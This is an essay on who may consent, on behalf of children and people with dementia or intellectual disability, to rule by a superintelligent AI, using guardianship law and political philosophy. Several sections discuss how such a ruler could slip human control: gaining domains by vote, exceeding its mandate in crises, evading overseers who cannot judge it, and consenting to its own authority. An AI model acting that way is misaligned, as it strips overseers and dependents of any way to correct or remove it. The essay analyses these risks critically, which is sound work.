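# Proxy consent for children and cognitively impaired people under superintelligent authority

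## Who cannot consent, and what they would be committed to

Proxy consent is agreement that one person gives on behalf of another who cannot give it. A mother signs the form for her son's operation. A court-appointed guardian picks a care home for a man who no longer knows what a care home is. Lawyers and medical ethicists developed the rules for decisions on this scale, about treatment, money and where to live. Writers on artificial intelligence have since raised the much larger question of whether people should accept government by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human or human institution. If humanity were asked, more than two billion people would be too young or too impaired to give an answer that the law would ordinarily accept. Others would have to answer for them or leave them out.

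Hardly anyone has written about proxy consent to superintelligent authority. The rules on guardianship predate the problem, and philosophers who ask what would make government by AI legitimate have mostly considered competent adults. Any answer has to come from working out how far rules made for smaller decisions apply to this one. Here, a *dependent* is a child or adult who cannot give valid consent to the decision at hand. A *proxy* is anyone who decides on a dependent's behalf, whether a parent, a guardian, an agent the dependent once chose, a court or a state.

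### What consent does

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, says that if A consents to B's doing something, B may do what would have been wrong without that consent. Suppose A goes abroad and lends B a car. B may drive it, and A's neighbour, who would otherwise have had good reason to stop B, no longer does. If A withdraws permission, both changes are reversed. A's consent has this effect because the car is A's. A has given up only A's own claim, so B still may not take the neighbour's car.

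Consent must also be informed and voluntary. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) points out, in discussing automated decision systems, that consent is voluntary only if the person has a reasonable alternative. A family that dislikes algorithmic school admissions may in theory find a school without them, but if that school is too far away to reach every morning, the family's acquiescence is very weak evidence of consent.

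Lazar calls accepting a government "authorisation", and treats it as a looser relative of consent that works through institutions and belongs to a group. Like lending a car, authorisation permits someone to act, but it also gives people some reason to follow the ruler's orders because of who gave them, whatever the orders are. For example, if a properly appointed litter constable tells a passer-by to pick up rubbish that somebody else dropped, the passer-by has some reason to do it.

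When people share their data with a digital platform, the company can draw inferences about others who shared nothing. Lazar doubts that consent works properly here, because those who click "agree" "lack authority to sign others up to suffer the costs". Lazar does not mention children or people with dementia, but the reasoning applies beyond data. If my permission works by giving up my own claims, it cannot give up yours, whether I am agreeing to data collection or to a form of government.

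Without qualification, though, the principle would rule out too much. Parents often impose burdens on their children by emigrating, changing religion, or taking a job in a town with bad schools. Most people think parents may do many of these things, so something must be added to Lazar's remark before it counts against proxies. It rules out *spillover*: an adult agrees to something for herself and treats the effects on others as covered by her own agreement. Proxy consent depends on a different claim, that the proxy has standing to exercise the dependent's rights on the dependent's behalf. On Lazar's principle, a father who votes to accept superintelligent rule does not thereby bind his daughter. If he can bind her at all, he needs a separate authority to act in her name, and the source and limits of that authority have to be explained.

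The tax code applies to infants even though nobody consents to it on their behalf. Perhaps a whole people could accept a superintelligence in the same way, without proxies, and dependents would be bound as members of the group. Lazar's *Lecture I* (2024), on government by algorithm, gives this some support. It argues that when governing power serves goods that only a group can have, its authority cannot rest on individual consent alone and needs the group's support. If that is right, it may be a mistake to seek a proxy's consent for each dependent.

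Collective authorisation, as Lazar describes it, depends heavily on safeguards that dependents cannot use themselves. The governed must be able to challenge decisions and ultimately replace those who make them. They must also be able to find out whether power is being used properly, and Lazar sets that standard by what a "reasonably competent" citizen could determine. Dependents are among the governed but fall below this standard, so other people have to do the checking and replacing for them. This is tolerable while somebody can do it, but it does not justify an arrangement in which nobody can.

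### An adviser, a removable ruler and an irrevocable grant

*Superintelligent authority* means that an AI far more capable than any human or institution holds final governing power over people. Many arrangements that might be called AI government fall short of this, so it matters exactly what is being proposed.

The superintelligence might only advise, studying a problem and making a recommendation while a human body decides. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, illustrates this with *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk-scoring program called COMPAS when passing sentence, but did not let the program determine the sentence. With such an adviser, the same parents, guardians and legislatures still decide, with better advice, so a dependent's formal position does not change. Rost cautions that human judges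 can keep a program advisory because they can still judge the case on their own. It is much less clear that a legislature could do the same with an adviser whose reasoning it cannot follow.

People might instead be offered a ruler they can remove. Rost develops a cautious version called "bounded superintelligent authority", in which the system governs only a stated domain, such as checking compliance with treaties. National and local institutions keep all powers not expressly handed over. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the system's role, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it at set intervals. In bolder versions, the system could govern nearly everything between renewals. Renewal is the important feature for dependents, because people who were children at the start can vote at a later one, and if the arrangement treats people with disabilities badly, their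 families and advocates have a chance to object with some effect.

An *irrevocable grant*, an acceptance of superintelligent authority that leaves no procedure for withdrawing it, has no such occasion. The best case for it is roughly that if the superintelligence governs better than people can, then a power to dismiss it is mostly a power to make a terrible mistake, and a frightened or badly informed electorate might use it. Lazar's framework suggests the reply that good results do not settle whether a ruler has the right to wield power. Lazar goes as far as saying that people have reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator. This will not persuade a reader who cares only about results, but that reader still needs some way to find out, forty years on, whether the results remain good, and some way to act on the answer.

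Rost also describes fiduciary theory, which holds that a state stands to its people somewhat as a trustee stands to a beneficiary. The theory suits dependents unusually well because it does not require the governed to choose their ruler, just as an infant does not choose a guardian. But it does require that the ruler act in their interest and that the arrangement remain revocable. An irrevocable grant of authority therefore plainly violates the theory that can most easily do without a dependent's consent.

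In practice, authority granted to a removable ruler may become irrevocable. Rost argues that a constitutional override is worth little if people cannot in practice use it against something that outperforms them at everything. Legislatures that see the system doing well may also hand it one domain after another, each time by a proper vote. In a pandemic or a financial collapse, it may exceed its mandate and receive approval afterwards. Rost compares such a ruler to the Roman dictator, an emergency ruler with a six-month limit. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned, but he was a fellow citizen of the people he ruled and had a reputation to lose.

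Rost leaves open the possibility that a superintelligence would come to accept correction through its own reasoning, because it saw the value of human trust. That might happen, but a proxy who agreed to a removable ruler would still run some risk of committing somebody else to a permanent one.

### How many people

Children make up most of those concerned. Liu (2024), in *How many children under 5 worldwide?*, tabulates estimates from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. They give 2,409 million people under 18 in 2025 and 2,413 million in 2024, when the world population was 8,162 million and nearly three people in ten were children. Of those children, 1,321 million were under ten, and few people would claim that a child of that age could accept or refuse a form of government. A seventeen-year-old, however, may understand a constitutional question better than many voters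 do.

The number of children will not fall much. UNICEF expects it to settle at around 2.3 billion by the 2050s. But every eighteen years, an entirely new group of people makes up that number. Nobody who will be under 18 in 2050 has been born yet, and a grant of authority with no end date would bind all of them too.

WHO's *Dementia* (2026) reports that 57 million people had dementia in 2021 and that there are nearly 10 million new cases a year. The 57 million includes people at every stage, so it overstates the number who could not give or refuse consent. Early on, a person may lose things, miss appointments and struggle for words but still know very well what they think about politics. Later, some people cannot recognise their own families.

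Intellectual disability is harder to count. WHO's best-known recent figure, from WHO and UNICEF's *Global report on children with developmental disabilities* (2023), is 317 million children and young people in 2019, but it covers every condition that contributes to a developmental disability, including autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and cerebral palsy. Many people with those conditions have no intellectual disability. A figure of 200 million people with intellectual disability also circulates. The National's *Intellectually disabled need better healthcare, forum hears* credits it to WHO and adds that 11 million of them live in the developing world. The 11 million figure can hardly be right, since *Prevalence of intellectual disability*, a meta-analysis of population studies, found the condition almost twice as common in low- and middle-income countries as in rich ones.

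The same meta-analysis puts prevalence at around 1% worldwide, which would be roughly 80 million people. Most have mild impairments: *Definitions, Classification, and Epidemiology of Intellectual Disability*, a textbook chapter, gives a ratio of six mild cases to every one that is moderate, severe or profound. If that ratio holds worldwide, about 12 million people are in the more serious group, and only some of them have profound disability. Many of the others could form a view on how they wish to be governed, particularly with help.

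These numbers are rough, and they overlap because a child with an intellectual disability is counted in two of them. Even so, children outnumber the other two groups combined by more than fifteen to one, and most children will one day be able to decide for themselves. Any rule about proxy consent to superintelligent authority will therefore apply mainly to people whose incapacity is temporary, but it would be a mistake to design the rule for them alone.

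### Who counts as the public

The best-known public demand for consent in this area does not address people who cannot consent. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence with many prominent signatories. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text, a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and stay under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the accompanying context paragraph, which describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

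Neither the sentence nor the context paragraph explains who belongs to the public, how much support would count as strong, or how to count people who cannot answer. A one-sentence petition can't fairly be expected to contain a theory of representation, and the signatories were addressing whether anyone should build a superintelligence, not whether one should rule. But the polling that accompanied it shows how children tend to be left out when nobody raises the matter. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% of US adults thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it could be made safe and controlled. These answers came only from adults in one country.

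Some researchers ask for more than buy-in. Rost mentions the argument that building superintelligence without explicit consent from the whole of humanity would be an impermissible imposition. Nobody could meet this condition if it is read literally, because newborns cannot explicitly consent to anything. Its defenders must either let proxies consent for those who cannot, or use "humanity" to mean only some human beings.

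### Three people and two questions

One example of someone who cannot consent is a six-year-old who has no opinion about constitutions and will be eighteen in twelve years. Another is a man with advanced dementia who held firm political views for most of his life, and whose old friends could still say what they were. A third is a woman who has had a profound intellectual disability from birth. She has likes, fears and people she trusts, but as far as anyone can tell she has never had a political opinion.

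None of them has *capacity* for this decision, meaning the ability to understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and to communicate a choice. The child does not have it yet, the man has lost it, and the woman will never have it. Because the man once had capacity, his proxy, his daughter, can ask what he would have chosen as well as what would be best for him, while the woman's proxy, her brother, can consider only her welfare and her present reactions.

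For each of these three people, we need to ask who, if anyone, may consent to superintelligent authority on their behalf, and whether that consent may be final. Being entitled to consent for someone doesn't settle whether the consent may be final. A parent, for example, can be the right person to choose a child's school but not the child's career. Final consent would also affect the three people differently. The child would grow into an adult with opinions about the arrangement and no way to act on them. The man might spend his last years under a government he had always opposed. The woman would probably never object in words, so if the arrangement went wrong for her, somebody else would need to notice and have the power to end it.

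## How incapacity is decided, and whether the test would cover everyone

Whoever defines incapacity also determines how many people need a proxy. England and Wales have a carefully worked-out test for adults in the first three sections of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, but they rely mostly on age for children.

### The test for adults

Under the Act, an assessor must start by assuming that a person has capacity, and anyone who claims otherwise must show that incapacity is more likely than not. Before finding that the person lacks capacity, the assessor must try every practicable form of help, such as explaining the choice in pictures or coming back at a time of day when the person is more alert. A foolish choice is not enough to prove incapacity.

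A person is unable to make a decision if they cannot understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or cannot communicate a choice. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding. The test is fairly easy to pass, since a person needs to remember the information only for as long as the decision takes, and someone who cannot speak may answer by blinking.

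The inability must also result from "an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, the mind or brain". Dementia, a stroke or heavy drinking would qualify. A healthy woman who signs a pension contract still has capacity, even if she understood none of it.

Each finding of incapacity covers one decision at one time. In 1993, before the Act, a High Court judge let a patient at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, refuse the amputation of a gangrenous foot. The man had paranoid schizophrenia and believed he had once been a great doctor, but he understood what the surgeons told him about his foot. An older legal tradition treated competence as all or nothing. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* argues that limited guardianship gives people with intellectual disabilities (the current term) more freedom without sacrificing protection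 they need.

### Age lines and their exceptions

The Act gives almost no powers over anyone under 16. English law treats people as adults at 18 but lets them consent to medical treatment at 16. An age threshold is crude, but it is predictable and easy to apply because nobody has to be assessed individually.

The main exception in England comes from a case that Victoria Gillick brought against government guidance allowing doctors, in some circumstances, to give contraception to girls under 16 without their parents' consent. The House of Lords ruled against her in 1985 by three to two. Lord Scarman reasoned that a parent's right to decide gives way once the child has enough understanding and intelligence to make up her own mind. Lawyers call such a child "Gillick competent". This competence is again judged one decision at a time. Some American states have a similar "mature minor" doctrine.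 When Tennessee's Supreme Court adopted it in 1987, it presumed that children between seven and fourteen lack capacity and that older ones have it, but allowed evidence to rebut either presumption.

These exceptions are less secure when the stakes are higher. In 1992 the English Court of Appeal authorised treatment that a 16-year-old with anorexia had refused, and held that a court may override even a competent minor. The Illinois Supreme Court had reached the opposite conclusion in 1989, in the case of a 17-year-old Jehovah's Witness with leukaemia who had refused blood transfusions.

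### "Do you accept this ruler permanently?"

Suppose an assessor puts this question to the six-year-old, the man with advanced dementia and the woman with a profound intellectual disability. The six-year-old clearly fails the Gillick test. A child of that age may understand that a new authority will rule everyone, but has little idea what seventy years under it would be like.

The man fails mainly on retaining and weighing information. The assessor should still test him on a good morning, with his daughter there, because he only needs to remember the question long enough to answer it. The woman fails on understanding. She communicates a good deal about food, music and the people around her, but as far as anyone can tell, no explanation is simple enough to give her the idea of a government.

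A 15-year-old who follows the news is a much harder case. She can explain who would rule, what powers the ruler would have and that nobody could ever withdraw them, so she does as well as many adults on understanding, retaining and communicating. It is less clear that she can weigh the choice, because it would bind her for decades and she does not yet know what she will want. In 2020 the High Court similarly doubted that 14- and 15-year-olds could weigh the long-term consequences of puberty blockers. The Court of Appeal overturned the judgment the next year and left doctors to assess each patient. No court has extended Gillick to the choice of a government, but if 15-year-olds were assessed individually in the same way, only some would pass.

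The worry about wishes not yet formed also applies to a thirty-year-old woman, who does not know what she will want at seventy or what the ruler will be doing by then. She still passes the English test, because it requires her to understand only the reasonably foreseeable consequences of her decision. The most important of these, that nobody can undo it, is easy to understand. The test may not be demanding enough for such a serious decision.

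### When the stakes raise the standard

Some philosophers think the standard of competence should rise with the risk of the decision. Bielby (2006), in *The Competence of Cognitively Vulnerable Participants to Consent to Biomedical Research*, describes the best-known version, by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. On their view, a patient needs little competence to accept a lumbar puncture for suspected meningitis, but a great deal to refuse a simple appendix operation. A patient may therefore be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Roberts (2017), in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, defends a related account, in which people earn a right to non-interference by showing that they can acquire knowledge, choose means to their ends, and form and revise a life plan. The riskier the decision, the better they must do these things.

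If this is right, accepting permanent rule by a superintelligence requires about the highest standard of competence possible, and perhaps no adult meets it. Refusing requires less, because someone who refuses can usually reconsider later. Our 15-year-old might therefore be competent to refuse the ruler but not to accept it. English medical law has the opposite bias, since it lets a competent 15-year-old accept treatment but allows a court to override her refusal. The standard for refusing the ruler would rise if refusal meant immediate disaster.

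Bielby rejects standards of competence that vary with risk. Bielby argues that a terminally ill patient who refuses life-sustaining treatment is not irrational just because the loss would be huge and irreversible, and that a competent patient is better placed than anyone else to judge that loss. This seems right about patients. But Bielby contrasts mountaineering, where the risk falls mainly on the climber, with neurosurgery, where it falls on somebody else and we rightly demand proof of skill. Accepting a permanent ruler for everyone is closer to neurosurgery, because it puts other people at risk.

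Den Hartogh (2015) argues in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* that doctors who vary the standard for competence are weighing the harm a choice would do, its importance to the person's own values, the intrusion of overruling it, and the person's abilities. Den Hartogh wants them to admit this and give up the idea of a threshold. That may describe hospital practice more honestly, but it would be dangerous to let a superintelligence do the weighing, because it could overrule anyone if it rated the harm of human error highly enough.

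Even if the standard is too high for any adult to accept permanent rule, it would not follow that all adults need a guardian. In *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, Bromwich and Millum (2026) divide competence into a power to give valid consent and a claim against being overruled for one's own good, two rights that rest on different grounds. On their view, a person could lack the first for some decision and keep the second. If nobody can validly consent to an irrevocable grant of authority, the natural conclusion is that nobody should make one.

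### A guardian for all adults

A bolder argument does not rely on consent. Parents govern children, and guardians govern some adults with intellectual disabilities, partly because they understand more and choose better. A superintelligence would do both better than any of us, so perhaps it could be everyone's guardian.

The philosopher Daniel Wikler examined a human version of this argument in "Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded" (1979). People of normal intelligence restrict the liberties of people with mild intellectual disabilities, for instance over contracts and money. Wikler asked why, if a gap in intelligence justifies this, exceptionally gifted people may not do the same to everyone else. Most of us accept the first restriction and reject the second, so we need a difference between them.

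Whether the test would cover everyone depends on whether competence is *relative* or a *threshold*. If it is relative, a normal adult is incompetent compared with a genius, and the argument for a universal guardian succeeds. If it is a threshold, anyone with enough ability for life's ordinary tasks is competent, and further ability makes little difference. A physicist and a bus driver can both understand a lease well enough to sign it. On this view, neither gifted people nor a superintelligence has a claim to rule normal adults. The English test also uses a threshold, since a person who can make the decision passes even if somebody else would make it better.

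Wikler saw that the threshold reply has a weakness. Societies decide how difficult life's tasks are, and ours has fitted its leases, forms and machines to people of average ability. A society of gifted people would make such tasks harder, and many of us would then fall below the threshold. A simpler society would let more people with mild disabilities manage alone. Where the threshold lies is therefore partly a question of distributive justice, about who should bear the burdens of a complicated society. Thirty years later, Wikler considered future people who had greatly enhanced their intelligence, and tentatively concluded that they might sometimes have a duty to treat the rest of us paternalistically.

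A superintelligence could raise the threshold for capacity quickly and without malice. It might draft a tax code that is fairer than ours but runs to a million pages, or let machines negotiate tenancies with thousands of conditions. After thirty years, an ordinary adult might be unable to rent a flat without its help, and it could then say truthfully that people cannot run their own lives.

Bielby uses "societal competence" to mean having enough skills to get by in a particular society on one's own behalf, and points out that when people lack it, the fault may lie with the society, as in one run only in the interests of exceptionally intelligent people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* describes a family of "social models" that take a similar view of disability in general, holding that a physical or mental characteristic limits people only or mainly because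 of social practices that exclude them. A superintelligence would also be unusually good at making things simple. It could presumably write a lease that everybody understands, so if it wrote leases that nobody could follow, its subjects' helplessness would be largely its own choice and a poor ground for its authority.

Simplicity has drawbacks, however, and people might reasonably accept a tax code they cannot understand in return for better hospitals. A capacity threshold protects ordinary adults only as long as someone other than the ruler controls how difficult ordinary life becomes.

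Equal rights might also survive without equal ability. Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, imagines a liberal democracy in which some families adopt genetic enhancement and others refuse it out of distrust. Their descendants differ greatly in intelligence and health, but Bognar sees no reason why they could not have the same civil and political rights. Officials also could not treat the refusal as a sign of incompetence, because that would be impermissibly paternalistic and would soon lead to coercion. Bognar reports that relational egalitarians, who care most about whether citizens stand as equals, reply that the abler group would dominate the other over time. Whichever view of Bognar's society is right, a superintelligent authority would hold final power from the start.

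The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring a right to command from superior knowledge. But his *Epistocratic Paternalism* allows that superior knowledge can plausibly justify taking charge if one person's competence is low enough and the other would do enough better, and suggests that this is part of why adults may govern children. A superintelligence might easily meet the second condition, but the first depends on the competence of the people it would rule, which its arrival would not lower.

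### Rulers we cannot judge

Rost argues that theories of government rest on an unstated assumption of "cognitive comparability", meaning that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. Rost tests this assumption by applying six conditions from political theory and AI safety research, each treated as necessary, to superintelligent authority that is bounded and removable.

| Condition | What it requires | Rost's finding |
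|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for the ruler's decisions | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | The ruler reveals its reasoning, answers for it and faces sanctions | Depends largely on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Human institutions can correct the ruler or shut it down | Unsolved, but may yield to technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can contest and control the ruler's power | Fails, and needs new theory |
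| Subsidiarity | The ruler acts only where lower levels of government cannot | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | The rest of government can survive the ruler's failure | Fails, but better design might help |

On legitimacy, Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw it. Better tools might solve the first problem. The second is worse, because a ruler whose advantage comes from thinking in ways we cannot would lose that advantage if limited to reasons we understand. We might instead judge the ruler by results, as we judge a central bank by inflation, but it could influence the measures we used, and it might be the only one able to tell whether they still reflected what we care about.

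Normally, when one accountability check is weak, the others still work. If a central bank explains itself badly, for example, legislators can still question its governor and appoint a different one. But all these checks rely on overseers who can tell good performance from bad, and Rost expects the checks to weaken together when overseers no longer can.

The idea of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree under anyone able to interfere with them at will, even a kind master who never does. The usual remedy is to reform the institution, but Rost argues that there is nothing to reform if the ruler's power comes from the gap in ability itself.

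Rost finds that superintelligent authority fails four of the six conditions for reasons built into the arrangement, and that two of those failures need theory nobody has yet written. Rost does not conclude that such authority could never be legitimate. An obvious objection is that the result is circular, because Rost applies tests from democratic theory to a ruler defined as beyond human understanding. Rost replies that the same tests produce mixed results for courts, central banks and the European Union. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that they are fair to something that isn't human. Rost's better reply is that we should state these democratic commitments openly and ask, for each failure, whether the fault lies with the ruler or the theory.

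Rost's argument also shows that the case for a universal guardian leaves out supervision. Guardianship can work even when guardian and ward have very different minds, because the judge who appoints the guardian and the nurse who notices bruises are about as able as the guardian. A ward's inferior ability has only ever justified guardianship under that kind of supervision. If a superintelligence were the guardian of all adults, nobody of comparable ability would be left to supervise it, unless people built a second system to do so and had some way of trusting that one.

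### Whether there should be a test at all

Many disability advocates object to capacity tests altogether, as does the committee that monitors the UN disability convention. In England, only a person with an impairment can fail the test. Suppose two neighbours sign the same ruinous loan without understanding it. The one with Down's syndrome may lose the right to decide, while the other keeps it. Assessors also have to judge what is going on in someone else's mind, and they may be quicker to doubt a disabled person who disagrees with them.

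Defenders of testing reply that without it, every signature would be binding. If a fraudster persuades a man with dementia to sell his house for a tenth of its value, a finding of incapacity gives his daughter a way to recover it. Supporters of permanent superintelligent rule could likewise go round care homes collecting acceptances from people who would say yes to any friendly visitor. This is a strong reason to refuse to treat some acceptances as binding, but a much weaker reason to give someone else control over the rest of the person's life. Bromwich and Millum divide competence into two rights, which makes it possible to reject an acceptance without giving anyone else that control.

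A natural compromise is to drop the impairment requirement and test everybody's abilities in the same way, as Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015 does. This is plainly fairer for the two neighbours. But the English requirement also protects healthy adults, who keep their legal capacity even when a decision is too difficult for them. Without that requirement, anyone who could not follow a superintelligence's proposal might count as incapable of deciding on it. The requirement also protects them only if impairment is measured against other humans, and a superintelligence might prefer to measure it against itself.

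The duty to help people understand could keep the test from covering everyone, if that duty applies to whoever makes the proposal. It makes sense to question someone's capacity when they cannot follow an explanation that most people can. But if hardly any adult can follow it, the proposer has not yet explained what it is asking them to accept, and should not treat their confusion as a reason to decide for them.

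## Who may act for a dependent

Knowing what is good for people doesn't by itself entitle anyone to decide for them. A doctor may understand a child's illness far better than the child's mother, but still needs her consent. Her authority comes from being the child's parent. Other proxies get theirs from appointment by the dependent, a place on a statutory list, a court order, or the state's duty to protect people who cannot protect themselves. The source of a proxy's authority also determines its scope and when it ends.

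### Sources of authority

American courts presume that parents act in their children's interests. In *Parham v. J.R.* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Georgia law that let parents apply to place their children in state mental hospitals. A lower court had ruled that each child must first have a hearing before an impartial tribunal. The justices disagreed, reasoning that parents have the maturity and experience that children lack and, more importantly, that affection usually leads parents to do what is best. A child's objection or the risk of a decision does not by itself give an official the right to decide.

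But the justices did not let parents commit a child on their word alone. A neutral person, who could be a doctor on the hospital's staff, had to investigate the child's background and interview the child, and had to be free to refuse admission. Someone independent also had to review periodically whether the child should stay.

The presumption also protects parents against outsiders who think they know better. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Troxel v. Granville* (2000), a mother in Washington State wanted to limit her daughters' visits to their late father's parents. A judge ordered longer visits because he thought they would be good for the girls. The mother won, and the lead opinion faulted the judge for giving no special weight to the view of a parent whom nobody had called unfit. Washington's Supreme Court had already held that the state may not make important decisions about children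 merely because it could make better ones. The same objection would apply to a superintelligence that offered to decide for our children.

Parental authority normally ends when the child becomes an adult, and courts can end it earlier for abuse or neglect.

Adults can choose a proxy in advance, usually by signing a power of attorney. Wrigley, in *Consent for others*, treats such a proxy's decisions as an extension of the person's own autonomy. Relatives the patient never appointed may know the patient's wishes well, but Wrigley holds that they can provide only advice about the patient, not consent. An appointed agent therefore has the best claim to speak in the dependent's name, though only within the terms of the appointment. If the man with advanced dementia once signed a health-care power of attorney for his daughter, she may refuse an operation for him, but he is unlikely to have meant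 to let her choose his government as well. He could also have cancelled the document at any time while he had capacity.

Many people never appoint anyone, so American states set an order of priority for choosing a guardian. In Alaska, according to Justia's *Guardianship Legal Forms*, the person's own nominee comes first, followed by the spouse, an adult child, a parent, and then more distant relatives and friends, with professional and public guardians last. Minnesota's statute, however, lets a court pass over someone with priority and choose someone lower on the list or not on it (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2025).

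The Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act of 2017, a model law for American states, relies less on kinship. The Kansas Judicial Council's *Proposed Legislation to enact the Uniform Adult Guardianship and Protective Proceedings Jurisdiction* (2024) reproduces the act with the drafters' comments. The act gives priority to any existing guardian, the person's nominee, the health-care agent and the spouse or partner, then ranks everyone else who has shown special care for the person equally. The court chooses among this last group based on their relationship with the person, their skills, the person's wishes and how closely their values match the person's.

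A guardian's power comes from a court order and remains under the court's control. Before appointing a guardian, the court must find clear and convincing evidence that no less restrictive arrangement would meet the person's needs. The dependent can ask the court to remove the guardian or end the guardianship, and the guardian must tell the court immediately if the dependent becomes able to exercise rights again. Relatives receive notice of important changes so they can watch for abuse. In an emergency, a court can appoint a guardian with much less procedure, but under the model text the appointment lasts at most 60 days, and the court can extend it only once, by up to 60 more. Someone who argues that humanity must accept a ruler at once to avoid a catastrophe could cite this as a precedent, but only for a ruler whose mandate expires within about four months.

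The state has its own protective power as *parens patriae* (Latin for "parent of the country"), which lets it require schooling and restrict child labour even when parents object. The Florida Supreme Court relied on this power in *Kirton v. Fields*, a case about a 14-year-old boy who died at a motor sports park. His father had signed a form releasing the park from liability, and his mother did not know that he was riding there. The court held that a parent may let a child take part in a risky activity but may not sign away the child's right to sue a business for negligence. The majority reasoned that such a release protects the business, not the child. A dissenting justice thought that the legislature should decide the matter and that the line between commercial and community activities was unclear.

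The Florida court's distinction applies fairly well here. A parent who agrees that a child will live under a superintelligence for now is accepting some risk, as the father did when he let his son ride. Agreeing that nobody may ever remove the superintelligence, whatever it does, is closer to signing the release.

### Loyalty and self-dealing

Guardians are fiduciaries, people who must use their power for someone else's benefit. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Duties of guardian for adult*, a guardian owes "the highest duty of good faith and care" and may not substitute personal moral, religious or philosophical beliefs for the dependent's. Washington Courts also list prudence and loyalty among the duties of a conservator, the American term for someone who manages a dependent's property. The conservator must therefore decide carefully and without regard to personal advantage.

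The ban on self-dealing enforces loyalty. The Washington State Legislature's *Transaction involving conflict of interest* makes a deal voidable (a court can cancel it) if the conservator's personal interests substantially conflict with their duties. The rule also covers deals with the conservator's spouse, children, siblings, lawyer or business. The only exception is for deals that a court authorises after notice to the people entitled to it. The Maine Legislature's *Transaction involving conflict of interest* is almost identical.

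*Conservator's Self-Dealing Set Aside Despite Court Approval*, a law firm's account of an Iowa case, shows how seriously courts can take self-dealing. Bessie Jordan, a retired teacher, owned most of a 423-acre farm. When she lost capacity, her nephew, a lawyer who already managed the farm, became her guardian and conservator. As her nursing home costs rose, he proposed selling her share to a company his wife owned. A court approved the sale, but it was later set aside.

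A guardian in this position may mean well. The nephew may have thought the price fair, but he was badly placed to judge it and his aunt could not check. Washington applies similar caution to the choice of guardian. FindLaw's *Who may be guardian for adult* states that the owner or an employee of a care home may not be guardian to one of its residents unless the two are related.

### Whether any proxy is free of conflict

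Nobody has applied these rules to an irrevocable grant of authority, and they fit awkwardly because every human proxy would live under the new ruler too. That alone cannot disqualify a parent, since parents share the effects of most decisions they make for their children. The justices in *Parham* described the interest at stake as normally a combination of the child's and the parents' concerns. A mother who moves her family to a safer country benefits too, and that does not discredit her decision.

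The problem arises when a proxy's interests differ from the dependent's. A father might have a fatal disease that the superintelligence could cure if it took power. He would gain decades of life, while his six-year-old would bear most of the risk that the ruler becomes worse after the father's death. Or the new ruler might pay for the care of the man with dementia, which would preserve his daughter's inheritance. She might still decide honestly, but a court would want someone else to review her decision.

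The state's conflict of interest is less obvious, because its officials would be giving up power. But they could still have a personal stake in the decision. Some might welcome the transfer if they faced problems they could not solve, or if the ruler offered them posts or immunity. Others might refuse a good ruler to keep their jobs. The state would also surrender its power as *parens patriae*, leaving dependents without the body that is supposed to step in when everyone else fails them.

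*Parham* offers some support for letting the state decide. Some of the children in Georgia's hospitals were wards of the state with no parents to apply for them, and the majority let the state agency speak for them on the same terms as a parent. But the justices acknowledged that a child without parents might be overlooked. J.R., himself a ward, may have stayed in hospital longer because officials had trouble finding him a foster home. Justice Brennan and two colleagues would have required a hearing before the state could commit its wards. A hearing seems even more appropriate when the state's decision would be permanent.

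The superintelligence itself has the clearest conflict of interest. If it consented to its own authority on behalf of dependents, it would be like a care-home owner who becomes guardian to all the residents and then signs contracts keeping them there for life. The rule against self-dealing would apply even if the superintelligence governed very well, because dependents would have nobody else to tell them whether it did.

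The rule against interested proxies may demand too much. If no human being is disinterested, an interested one may have to answer for the child. Courts have a similar "rule of necessity" for cases in which every judge has an interest. In *United States v. Will* (1980), the US Supreme Court decided a dispute over federal judges' pay, including the justices' own, because no judge without a stake was available. This argument is good where a decision cannot wait, and it may justify a conflicted proxy in accepting a temporary ruler to avert a disaster. It is a much weaker justification for accepting a permanent ruler, since somebody could settle the question of permanence later, when the child might be able to answer it themselves.

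### Carrie Buck's representatives

A dependent can have a guardian, a lawyer and several appeals, and still have nobody acting in her interests. Carrie Buck was 17 when her foster parents had her committed to the Virginia State Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded in 1924. She had just had a baby and later said that a relative of her foster parents had raped her. The Colony's superintendent, Albert Priddy, chose her case to test Virginia's new sterilisation law.

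The law required that Carrie Buck have a guardian, so a court appointed Robert Shelton, who hired Irving Whitehead as her lawyer. The historian Paul Lombardo, who reconstructed the case from archives in the 1980s, found that Whitehead had served on the Colony's board, had supported Priddy's earlier sterilisations, and had been friends since childhood with Aubrey Strode, the Colony's lawyer. The Colony paid Whitehead. Strode presented about a dozen witnesses. Whitehead called none, although school records would have shown that Buck had been an ordinary pupil. After Virginia's highest court upheld the order, Whitehead and Strode assured the Colony's board that the case was in good shape to go to the US Supreme Court.

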